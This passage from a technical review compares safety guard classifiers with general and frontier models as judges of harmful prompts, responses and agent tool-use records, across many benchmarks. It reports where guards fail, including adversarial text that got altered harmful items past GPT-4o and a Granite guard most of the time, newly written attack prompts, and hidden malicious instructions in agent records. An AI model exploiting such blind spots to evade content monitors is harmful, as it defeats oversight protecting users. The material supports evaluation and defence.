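| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots), F1 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 26 |

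Toxic Chat T5 has 0.74 billion parameters and was trained only on ToxicChat. It has the best ToxicChat score of all the models, 40 points above Llama Guard 2, but it caught only 30% of the HarmBench requests, which ask directly for help with a crime. Llama Guard 2 caught 81%. A company that chose its guard by ToxicChat score alone would therefore have picked a model that misses most such requests.

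Llama Guard scored zero on ConvAbuse because it caught none of the roughly 130 abusive conversations. This was due more to its training than to its ability, since the two Aegis-Guards, which NVIDIA made by training the same model further, scored 66.3 and 67.6. Detoxify Multilingual, a comment filter with 0.28 billion parameters, did well on ConvAbuse because it was trained on online insults, but it recognised almost no harmful requests.

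MD-Judge performs the most evenly of these guards, and its training data were also the most varied. *PolyGuard* (a dataset, not the multilingual guard of the same name) covers eight domains, such as finance, law and code generation. It reports similar unevenness in 19 guardrail models, many of which had F1 scores that varied widely from one type of risk to another.

GuardBench also helps show how much the choice of ToxicChat version affects scores. Bassani and Sanchez used all 5,083 test prompts, while WildGuard's developers used only the 2,853 that people had labelled. All four guards that are in both tests scored lower on the full set. The first two Llama Guards and the lenient Aegis-Guard each lost about 5 points, and the strict Aegis-Guard fell from 70.0 to 57.7. The drop probably comes from the additional prompts, which Perspective API had rated innocuous, because the same guards' scores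 differ by less than 2 points on the OpenAI set, which both teams used whole. The strict guard would have needed to flag only 7% to 9% of the more than 2,200 additional prompts to lose 12.3 points.

### The GuardBench leaderboard

GuardBench later gained an online leaderboard with 15 guards. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places. The leaderboard includes no general-purpose models, frontier or smaller, and no one seems to have published results for a frontier model on the whole benchmark.

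Each guard's average is over six F1 scores: one for English prompts, one for English responses and four for translations of the prompts. The table gives a selection. The last row is for a program that flags everything, and was calculated from the make-up of the datasets.

| Guard | English prompts | English responses | Translated prompts, mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
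| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 85.0 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 |
| MD-Judge | 86.1 | 85.9 | 68.5 | 74.3 |
| Llama Guard | 81.6 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 72.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.4 | 61.3 | 71.6 | 70.9 |
| Flagging everything | 76 | 68 | 76 | about 74 |

Since four of the six scores are for translations, the average is mainly a measure of how well a guard copes with German, French, Italian and Spanish. MD-Judge ranks 11th of 15 overall but would be fifth on the two English scores alone. (Its English response score has some help from BeaverTails, which it trained on and which seems to make up a third of that data.)

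Flagging every prompt would earn a higher average F1 than Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, because about 61% of the prompts are unsafe. The two guards may still be useful, since being reluctant to flag prompts also lowers F1 on such data, and ShieldGemma is very reluctant. The leaderboard publishes only F1, so readers can't tell whether a low-scoring guard is reluctant to flag or bad at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Granite Guardian's lead is large enough to be meaningful in either case.

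### Artificial Analysis and gpt-oss

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) tests newer guards on fewer datasets. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts (5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest). The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. A model that flagged every prompt would score about 46, compared with 74 on the GuardBench leaderboard, so false alarms lower the score far more here.

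The specialist guards include Qwen3Guard 8B, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, two Llama Guards, Granite Guardian 4.1 and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. The comparison also includes OpenAI's hosted moderation service and several guards from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently.

The two general-purpose models in this evaluation are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which are open but not frontier models. They scored about 11 points below GPT-5 on OpenAI's internal test with several policies at once. Beating gpt-oss in this evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a guard would beat a frontier model.

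The instructions also make the comparison with gpt-oss less fair. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a full policy with nine groups of harms, definitions, exceptions for harmless mentions of sensitive topics, and six worked examples. It gave plain gpt-oss a short instruction to decide whether a text safety guardrail should block the content, with no list of harms. Since gpt-oss-safeguard is a further-trained gpt-oss, running both with the same policy would have isolated the effect of guard training. Without that, a difference between them could come from the training, the policy or the examples. Artificial Analysis calls the gpt-oss results exploratory.

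It published the scores as interactive charts instead of a table, and its written conclusion is that no single guard is best. OpenAI's own test is still better evidence of what guard training adds to gpt-oss.

The main strength of the Artificial Analysis test is that it measures recall, false alarms and speed separately. To measure speed, the company sent each model 450 prompts one at a time and recorded how long each full answer took. It ran all the downloadable models on its own servers with the same class of graphics processor, so their times are comparable, unlike figures from different papers. A filter delays every message, so a small gain in F1 may not be worth a long wait.

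In December 2026 the company also released a safety index for general models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It doesn't measure how accurately models label other people's text, so it can't replace a test of frontier judges.

### Safety-Flag: general models and guards on identical items

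*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general models and guards on the same items from seven benchmarks: BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard, Aegis, ToxiGen (statements about groups of people), Ethics (everyday moral judgments) and ToxiChat (Reddit dialogues). Hu took 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, for a total of about 1,400. ToxiChat is a different dataset from ToxicChat.

The six general models have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the four guards are Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B and Aegis-Guard. Hu left the Ethics benchmark out of the comparison between the two groups because content filters don't screen for immoral acts such as breaking a promise. The table shows the results on the other six benchmarks. Each figure for a single general model is an average of Hu's per-benchmark results.

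| Model | Type | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | guard | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | general | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | general | 28% | 8% | 18% |
| Aegis-Guard 7B | guard | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | general | 40% | 11% | 25% |
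| ShieldGemma 9B | guard | 4% | 50% | 27% |
| OLMo-2-7B | general | 11% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | general | 82% | 9% | 46% |

Hu's main finding is that guards raise fewer false alarms than general models, but several miss more harm outside the categories they cover. The general models flagged an average of 33% of safe items, and all four guards flagged a smaller share. Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half, compared with an average of 18% for the general models. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful content in BeaverTails, which has 14 categories.

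Guards and general models overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. The best classifier is a guard and the worst is a general model, but the two groups alternate in between. WildGuard, which ranks first, also benefits somewhat from its training data, which include prompts from the WildGuard and Aegis projects.

### The order of the answers

The general models' high false-alarm rate comes partly from how Hu posed the question. The general models had to choose between option A, which flags the text, and option B, which doesn't, while the guards answered in their usual format. Some language models tend to choose a particular letter regardless of what it stands for, so Hu checked for this by swapping the letters for four of the general models on three benchmarks.

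Swapping the answer letters reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B flagged from 97% to 33%. On XSTest and WildGuard together, the four models' average false-alarm rate fell from 34% to 18%, while the share of harmful items they missed stayed at about 14%. OLMo, however, flagged more on WildGuard after the swap. With the letters swapped, the guards' lead on false alarms might have been about half as large, although Hu ran this check on only part of the data.

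### Confidence scores

Hu also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90 of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. The general models averaged a calibration error of 0.205, and the guards ranged from 0.076 to 0.178. On benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data, the guards averaged 0.13.

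All six general models were too confident, but that is easy to correct. The method is called temperature scaling. It takes the log-odds of a verdict, log(p / (1 − p)), and divides them by a constant T, which one fits on a labelled sample. The best values of T were between 2.7 and 9.0. With T = 6, for example, a confidence of 99% becomes about 68%. The correction reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict, and five of the six general models ended up at about 0.05 or lower. That is better than any of the guards in their original state, so calibration isn't a strong reason to prefer a guard. (A guard could have the same correction, of course.)

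The correction requires token probabilities, which some frontier models don't provide. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that Hu ran for reference, gave only a verdict and a self-reported confidence from 1 to 10.

Confidence is also useful for choosing which items a person should check. When Hu removed the half of the items on which Qwen2.5-32B was least confident, the model's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when wrong. On Hu's summary measure of how well confidence serves this purpose, WildGuard, Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3 did better than the average general model, and ShieldGemma did worse.

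### Which errors matter more

Hu weighs the two kinds of error with a simple cost formula:

cost = (1 − b) × F + b × c × M

b is the base rate, F is the false-alarm rate, M is the share of harmful items missed, and c is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu applied the formula only to the general models, but it works just as well for the guards.

If 5% of messages are harmful and misses and false alarms are equally bad, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 have the lowest weighted error in the table, at about 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 for WildGuard. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, WildGuard has the lowest at 0.18, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 0.22, Qwen2.5-32B at 0.24 and ShieldGemma at 0.29. ShieldGemma can therefore be the best or one of the worst of these classifiers, depending on how much worse an operator considers a miss than a false alarm. The calculation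 assumes that ordinary messages cause false alarms as often as safe benchmark items do, which is probably too pessimistic because the XSTest and WildGuard datasets contain safe prompts designed to look harmful.

Safety-Flag gives both error rates for every model, so a reader can put its results into the formula, which isn't possible with GuardBench's F1 scores. GuardBench covers far more types of text, which makes it better for finding a guard's blind spots. Safety-Flag is also limited by its size. It has only about 100 safe items per benchmark, so a false-alarm rate of 20% on any one benchmark has a margin of error of about 8 points, and only the totals are reliable enough to separate close competitors.

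### Closed models in Safety-Flag

Hu tested small versions of two closed models on all seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 10% of the safe items and missed 19% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. Both missed harmful items more often than they flagged safe ones, whereas GPT-4 in Meta's tests flagged far more safe items than the guards did. Evidently, not all general models flag too much when used as zero-shot judges, and not even all of OpenAI's do.

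Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, appear in Safety-Flag only as auditors. Hu wanted to check that converting each benchmark's labels to "flag" or "do not flag" had not distorted them, so the two models labelled 150 items under the benchmark's policy without seeing the existing labels. Hu reports their agreement with those labels as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Because half of the items are harmful, chance agreement is 50%, and one can convert kappa back into accuracy:

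accuracy = 0.5 + kappa / 2

GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.894, which means it matched the labels on about 142 of the 150 items. Claude had a kappa of 0.867, which means it matched on about 140. Without Ethics, they matched the labels on about 118 and 116 of 125 items, or 94% and 93%. The best guard, WildGuard, was right on 88% of its items.

This is the closest any of the three evaluations comes to comparing guards with zero-shot frontier judges, and it favours the frontier judges. But it is a by-product of a check on the labels. The sample has only 25 items per benchmark and none from ToxiGen, while the guards' figures include ToxiGen and about ten times as many items. The lead also varied across benchmarks. On Aegis, GPT-5.5 matched about 21 of the 25 labels and Claude about 20, while both matched every label on XSTest. Hu has released the item lists and all the guards' verdicts, so running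 a current frontier model on the full set would cost little and provide the missing direct comparison.

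## Tests on material unlike the guards' training data

Guards can fail badly on text unlike their training data. Llama Guard caught none of GuardBench's abusive conversations, and Llama Guard 2's F1 was about 40 points lower on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts than on its direct ones. Frontier models may do better on such text because they are much larger and have learned from far more text. But size might hardly matter, and guards might fail because nobody trained them on the right kind of material. In that case, an operator with unusual traffic would be better off collecting examples and training a small guard than paying for a frontier judge.

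### Public and newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. The main measure was accuracy, the share of prompts a guard judged correctly. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8%, but Qwen3Guard judged only a third of the new prompts correctly.

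| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 84% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82% | 43–50% |
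| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 50% | 46–53% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. (The last column gives a range because it depends on how many of those 10 a guard judged correctly.)

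This difference in mix inflates some of the gaps. A guard that lets nearly everything through classifies most harmless prompts correctly, which raises its accuracy on the public set but barely affects it on the new one. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap probably reflects the mix alone. But Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from 90% of harmful prompts to about a third, and WildGuard's fell too.

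Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young concludes from this that it generalises best. But a guard that guessed at random would lose nothing, and Granite Guardian was not much better than random. Across the whole test, it caught half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public prompts, or close copies, were in the guards' training data, but acknowledges that the paper cannot prove this. The guards may instead have learned the style of public prompts without memorising any of them, or the new prompts may require more ability. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, which makes them harder than a random sample of new attacks. Disagreement over policy may also be a cause, since some of the published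 examples break no rule in most guards' policies. Testing the guards on fresh prompts in the same style as the public ones would help to settle the matter, because accuracy should fall on those too if contamination is the cause.

With 145 prompts, each accuracy figure on the new set has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is small compared with Qwen3Guard's drop, but larger than Granite's gap. Young tested no frontier judges, citing terms of service that restrict adversarial testing of commercial systems, so the study can't show whether a frontier model would have lost less accuracy.

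### Professional jargon

Some requests look harmless to anyone who doesn't know a technical term. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so somebody who asks how to hide large haircuts may want to mislead investors. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 2,275 such items from finance, medicine and law. The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. Three other large models labelled the results, and authors with banking experience checked the financial part.

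| Classifier | Prompts, F1 | Responses, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard 7B | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive 7B | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The main comparison includes no zero-shot frontier judge, but it shows that a guard's size explains little of its performance. ShieldGemma, the largest model in the table with a known size, misses nearly all the harmful content. Most professional misconduct falls outside its narrow policy. WildGuard does fairly well on the prompts, although it had no special training in these fields.

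ExpGuard's test data came from the same pipeline as its training data, which gives it an advantage. Choi and colleagues measured part of that advantage by retraining the guard without its roughly 20,000 examples from the three fields. Its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3, about one point above WildGuard's, so the specialised examples account for nearly all of its lead on prompts. On responses, its F1 fell by only 0.7 points. Its 15-point lead over WildGuard there must come from something else, perhaps the rest of its training data, which may include answers by the same models that wrote the test responses.

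### Rules from official documents

The PolyGuard dataset, also known as GuardSet-X, bases its definitions of harm on sources other than the guard developers' policies. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 documents, including platforms' conduct rules, the EU AI Act and guidance from bar associations. For each rule, they had a language model with few safety restrictions write one text that breaks it and a similar text that complies. The data are therefore balanced, and a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67.

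The test covers 19 classifiers, including GPT-4o used as a judge. The table shows GPT-4o's F1 beside those of several guards. The last column is the unweighted mean of the paper's 12 domain and subdomain scores.

| Classifier | Social media | Finance | Law | Code | Mean of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 76.5 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 75.0 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 | 74.4 |
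| WildGuard 7B | 75.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.2 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 45.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 24.0 |

GPT-4o leads on social media but ranks fifth overall, almost 6 points behind a guard with 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues suggest that IBM's Granite guards do well in finance, education and human resources because their training emphasised formal business text. If so, a small guard beat a large general model because its training happened to include writing similar to the test material.

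In the same study, Kang and colleagues took items that five leading classifiers had all caught and added text designed to mislead a classifier. The altered items got past GPT-4o 65% of the time, a 5-billion-parameter Granite guard 93% of the time, and WildGuard only 20% of the time. WildGuard's training on adversarial prompts probably helped, although these attacks were of a different kind.

### Records of agents using tools

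Guards have so far done worst on records of AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a search engine. A record lists the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. The classifier has to decide whether the agent did anything unsafe. If a web page contains a hidden malicious instruction and the agent ignores it, the record counts as safe.

In January, *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren et al., 2026) compared general models and guards on three sets of such records. Other researchers made R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, and the team's own laboratory made ATBench, which had 500 records. In April, the *ATBench* paper (Li, Luo et al., 2026) released a harder version of the benchmark with 1,000 longer records, in which a risk planted early may take effect only several turns later. The table gives F1 on all four sets.

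| Classifier | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench, 500 records | ATBench, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.3 | 74.2 | 68.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 92.7 | 81.2 | 93.0 | 71.1 |
| ShieldAgent (a guard for agents) | 84.6 | 82.9 | 70.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 63.2 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 41.7 |
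| Llama Guard 3 8B | 56.7 | 37.4 | 12.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 9.0 | 25.1 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 2.0 | 10.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Flagging everything | 69 | 71 | 67 | 66 |

Both ShieldGemma models caught 1% of the unsafe records in R-Judge and no more than 7% in the other two sets. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard did better in some cases but still missed most of the unsafe records in ATBench. *AgentDoG* suggests that the general models probably lead because they are better at following a new task description and because the ordinary guards had never trained on agent records.

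The guards also received different instructions from the general models. The general models' prompt explained the task and told them to look for unsafe actions anywhere in the record. The guards kept their own templates. Those of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard request a judgment of only the last message, so a guard could judge that message correctly and still miss an unsafe action in the middle of the record. ShieldGemma's input limit was too short for whole records, so it received one turn at a time, with a policy about hate speech and similar content.

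These results therefore show how a chat guard performs when an operator installs it on an agent without changing anything. They are much weaker evidence of how well the guards could perform with a suitable instruction, though such an instruction might not help much. When the team tried its own template on the guards for a related task, naming the type of risk, the guards did not follow it well.

To build its own guard, AgentDoG, the team generated over 100,000 agent records, kept about half after quality checks, and trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, to label them. AgentDoG slightly outscored GPT-5.2 on all three of the original test sets, although Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than AgentDoG on R-Judge.

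On the harder ATBench, AgentDoG lost 22 points and GPT-5.2 lost 19. The F1 scores still look close, but AgentDoG had become far too quick to flag. By calculation from precision and recall, it flagged about 61% of the safe records, up from 10% on the earlier version. GPT-5.2 flagged about 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 23%. AgentDoG's accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 69.0% for GPT-5.2 and 75.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small guard's skill on a new kind of material can thus be fragile, even when the harder test comes from the same laboratory. (GPT-5.2's score on the earlier version is also flattering, because it was one of four models that helped to label those records.)

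### One small guard for several formats

AgentDoG handles agent records, and other specialised guards handle other formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a single small guard to handle several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, records of one agent and records of several agents working together. They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on all the versions. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the training made the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats more similar, to reduce the format's effect on the verdict.

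The three main tests are ATBench (the 1,000-record version), PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, which use formats or policies that were not in the guards' training data. In PolicyGuardBench, the classifier judges whether an agent's record breaks a given policy, and in DynaBench it judges conversations against policies that change from item to item.

| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Mean |
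|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |

GPT-5.2 has the best mean by a wide margin. UniGuard's mean is two points above Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 45 points above that of the model it started from, and its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. The three specialised guards each beat the other guards on the benchmark that matches their training, and PolicyGuard also beats GPT-5.2 by 6 points on its matching benchmark. The specialised guards do less well on the other benchmarks, and PolicyGuard misses nearly all the unsafe records in ATBench.

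UniGuard's F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is exactly what a program would score by flagging all 1,000 records, and GPT-5.2's score is nearly the same at 66.5. F1 alone isn't enough to tell whether either model distinguishes safe from unsafe records or flags nearly all of them, so matching GPT-5.2 here is weak evidence that UniGuard works well. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 at 71.8 on this benchmark, probably with a different instruction. Pham and colleagues also caution that they tested new formats, and that the guard may not cope with new kinds of harm or new tools.

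### Size or training coverage

Guards and frontier models differ in both size and training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Several of these studies also tested related models that differ mainly in size or mainly in training. The figures are F1 scores.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | | | |
| ShieldGemma, 9B to 27B | R-Judge | 2.0 | 2.0 |
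| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B to 4B | ATBench, 1,000 records | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B to 4B | DynaBench | 56.7 | 70.4 |
| UniGuard, 0.6B to 8B | ATBench, 1,000 records | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 general model, 4B to 235B | R-Judge | 67.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 general model, 4B to 235B | ATBench, 1,000 records | 25.5 | 60.8 |
| **Training** | | | |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on agent records (AgentDoG) | R-Judge | 67.6 | 92.7 |
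| Qwen3 4B, trained on agent records (AgentDoG) | ATBench, 1,000 records | 25.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, trained on several formats (UniGuard) | PolicyGuardBench | 4.3 | 64.8 |
| ExpGuard, with professional examples added | its own prompts | 85.3 | 93.3 |

For guards, training coverage matters more than size. Tripling ShieldGemma's size did not improve its performance on R-Judge, whereas training on the right examples made a 4-billion-parameter model that had been worse than useless competitive with GPT-5.2. Removing single-agent records from UniGuard's training data lowered its scores by about 4 points on both ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, while enlarging the guard to 8 billion parameters raised them by at most one. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used coverage differently, by sending each conversation to a guard trained for that type of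 threat. Their system generalised better to outside data than strong existing guards.

Some papers suggest that smaller guards may generalise better. Young found the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 more accurate than the 8B version, and Kang and colleagues found that it had a higher average F1. But Kang and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the 1B version's flags were wrong in every domain, as they would be for random flags on balanced data. Its average F1 was higher only because the 8B version flagged so little in many domains, which lowers F1 sharply.

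Size does help general models, though. The largest Qwen3 model scored 19 points higher than the 4B one on R-Judge and 35 points higher on the harder ATBench, with the same instruction and no guard training. A larger general model is probably better at interpreting a new instruction. Most guards in these tests could not benefit from this because their training had limited them to one question and one format. Qwen3Guard may be an exception on DynaBench, where it gained 14 points from size alone.

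It is unclear how much of the frontier models' strength on material unlike the guards' training data comes from size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' sizes or full training data. These models were probably trained on many agent records, professional texts and policy documents, so material that is new to a guard may closely resemble GPT-5.2's training data.

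## Effects of the policy text, the threshold and the training mix

The differences between guards and frontier judges are often small. Across the 13 F1 scores reported for both WildGuard and GPT-4 in 2024, the median gap was 1.9 points and the largest was 5.3. In the papers that introduced Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the overall gaps on the developers' own data were about 2 to 8 points. Some choices that have little to do with the type of classifier can change a score by more than these gaps. The table gives F1 × 100, and each row changes one of these choices.

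| Classifier and benchmark | What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ToxicChat | MD-Judge's policy replaces its developer's | 41.5 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenAI Moderation | the same | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | the benchmark's policy and examples replace the guard's own policy | 66 | 70 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, ToxicChat | the best threshold replaces the standard one | 25.4 | at least 46 |
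| WildGuard, ToxicChat | training without real users' prompts | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| WildGuard, HarmBench | training without direct synthetic prompts | 98.9 | 79.3 |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | five other base models, same training data | 70.8 | 71.1 to 73.8 |

### Policy text

The first two rows come from GuardBench, where Bassani and Sanchez ran the general model Mistral-7B once with its developer's moderation instruction and once with the policy written for MD-Judge. On ToxicChat, Mistral scored lower than all six guards in the test when given its developer's instruction, but higher than three of them when given the MD-Judge policy.

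The paper doesn't give precision and recall for ToxicChat, but the change probably reduced false alarms a lot. For example, if Mistral caught 90% of the toxic prompts both times, its false-alarm rate must have fallen from about 18% to 6%. Its recall rose on most of the datasets that contain only unsafe prompts, so it didn't simply become more reluctant to flag.

The new policy raised Mistral's score on 32 of the 36 English datasets, but the score dropped sharply on two of the other four. Recall on Do Anything Now, a set of forbidden questions, fell from 81% to 57%, and F1 on the HarmfulQA conversations fell from 64.8 to 42.7.

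The experiment also roughly indicates what MD-Judge gained from its training. MD-Judge beat Mistral on 33 of the 36 English datasets when each used its own policy, but on only 19, with one tie, when they shared a policy. Mistral also did better on all four sets of translated prompts. MD-Judge kept leads of about 15 points on ToxicChat and BeaverTails, which were both in its training data. Much of the benefit of guard training in this case therefore seems to have come from familiarity with particular datasets, and a well-written instruction could supply a good part of the rest.

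Bassani and Sanchez point out that the two policies overlap a lot in meaning but differ in wording and structure. It is therefore unclear which difference mattered, and an operator who wants the same gain may have to use trial and error.

Changing the policy improved Llama Guard less. Inan and colleagues tested it on the OpenAI Moderation set, whose categories differ from Meta's. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's policy and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's moderation service. The examples included safe texts that looked unsafe, which presumably helped to show what OpenAI counted as unsafe.

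These gains aren't directly comparable with Mistral's, because a policy that only makes a classifier stricter or more lenient changes F1 but not AUPRC. But it's also plausible that a guard trained on one policy responds less to a new one than a general model would.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on filtering harmful web pages out of language-model training data, reports a similar test on Llama Guard 3. On the OpenAI set, the model had an F1 of 66 with its own categories, 68 with the dataset's descriptions and 70 with two examples per category added. Its recall fell from 81% to 78%, but its calculated false-alarm rate fell more, from about 29% to 20%.

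The best classifier in that test was GPT-4o with a long instruction the team wrote for web pages. It had a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 80. In the GuardReasoner test, GPT-4o scored 62.3 on the same dataset with a plain instruction and 76.8 when told to reason step by step. Refusals probably lowered the plain score, because that test counted them as "harmful". Even so, a range of almost 18 points for one model on one dataset is several times the usual gap between a guard and a frontier judge.

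The Microsoft instruction contains worked examples, so GPT-4o was not a zero-shot judge here. Mendu and colleagues also refined the instruction over several rounds on pages from Common Crawl, one of the sources of the OpenAI set. The instruction may not work as well on chatbot prompts.

It certainly didn't carry over to other models. On 491 web pages labelled by experts, the instruction gave these results:

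| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 83 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 35 |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 6 |

Mendu and colleagues expected this because they had tuned the instruction on GPT-4o. When a comparison gives every general model the same instruction, the ranking may partly reflect which model the researchers used when they wrote it.

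### Three scores for Llama Guard on ToxicChat

The first Llama Guard has at least three published F1 scores on ToxicChat. Rao and colleagues list 61.6, and Bassani and Sanchez list 56.1. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), an NVIDIA paper about keeping chatbots on topic, lists 55.

The two lower scores are probably the same result. Both papers used all 5,083 test prompts and, apparently, the guard's own policy. Sreedhar and colleagues report a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.47, which gives an F1 of about 55.6. Rounding could account for nearly all of the remaining difference.

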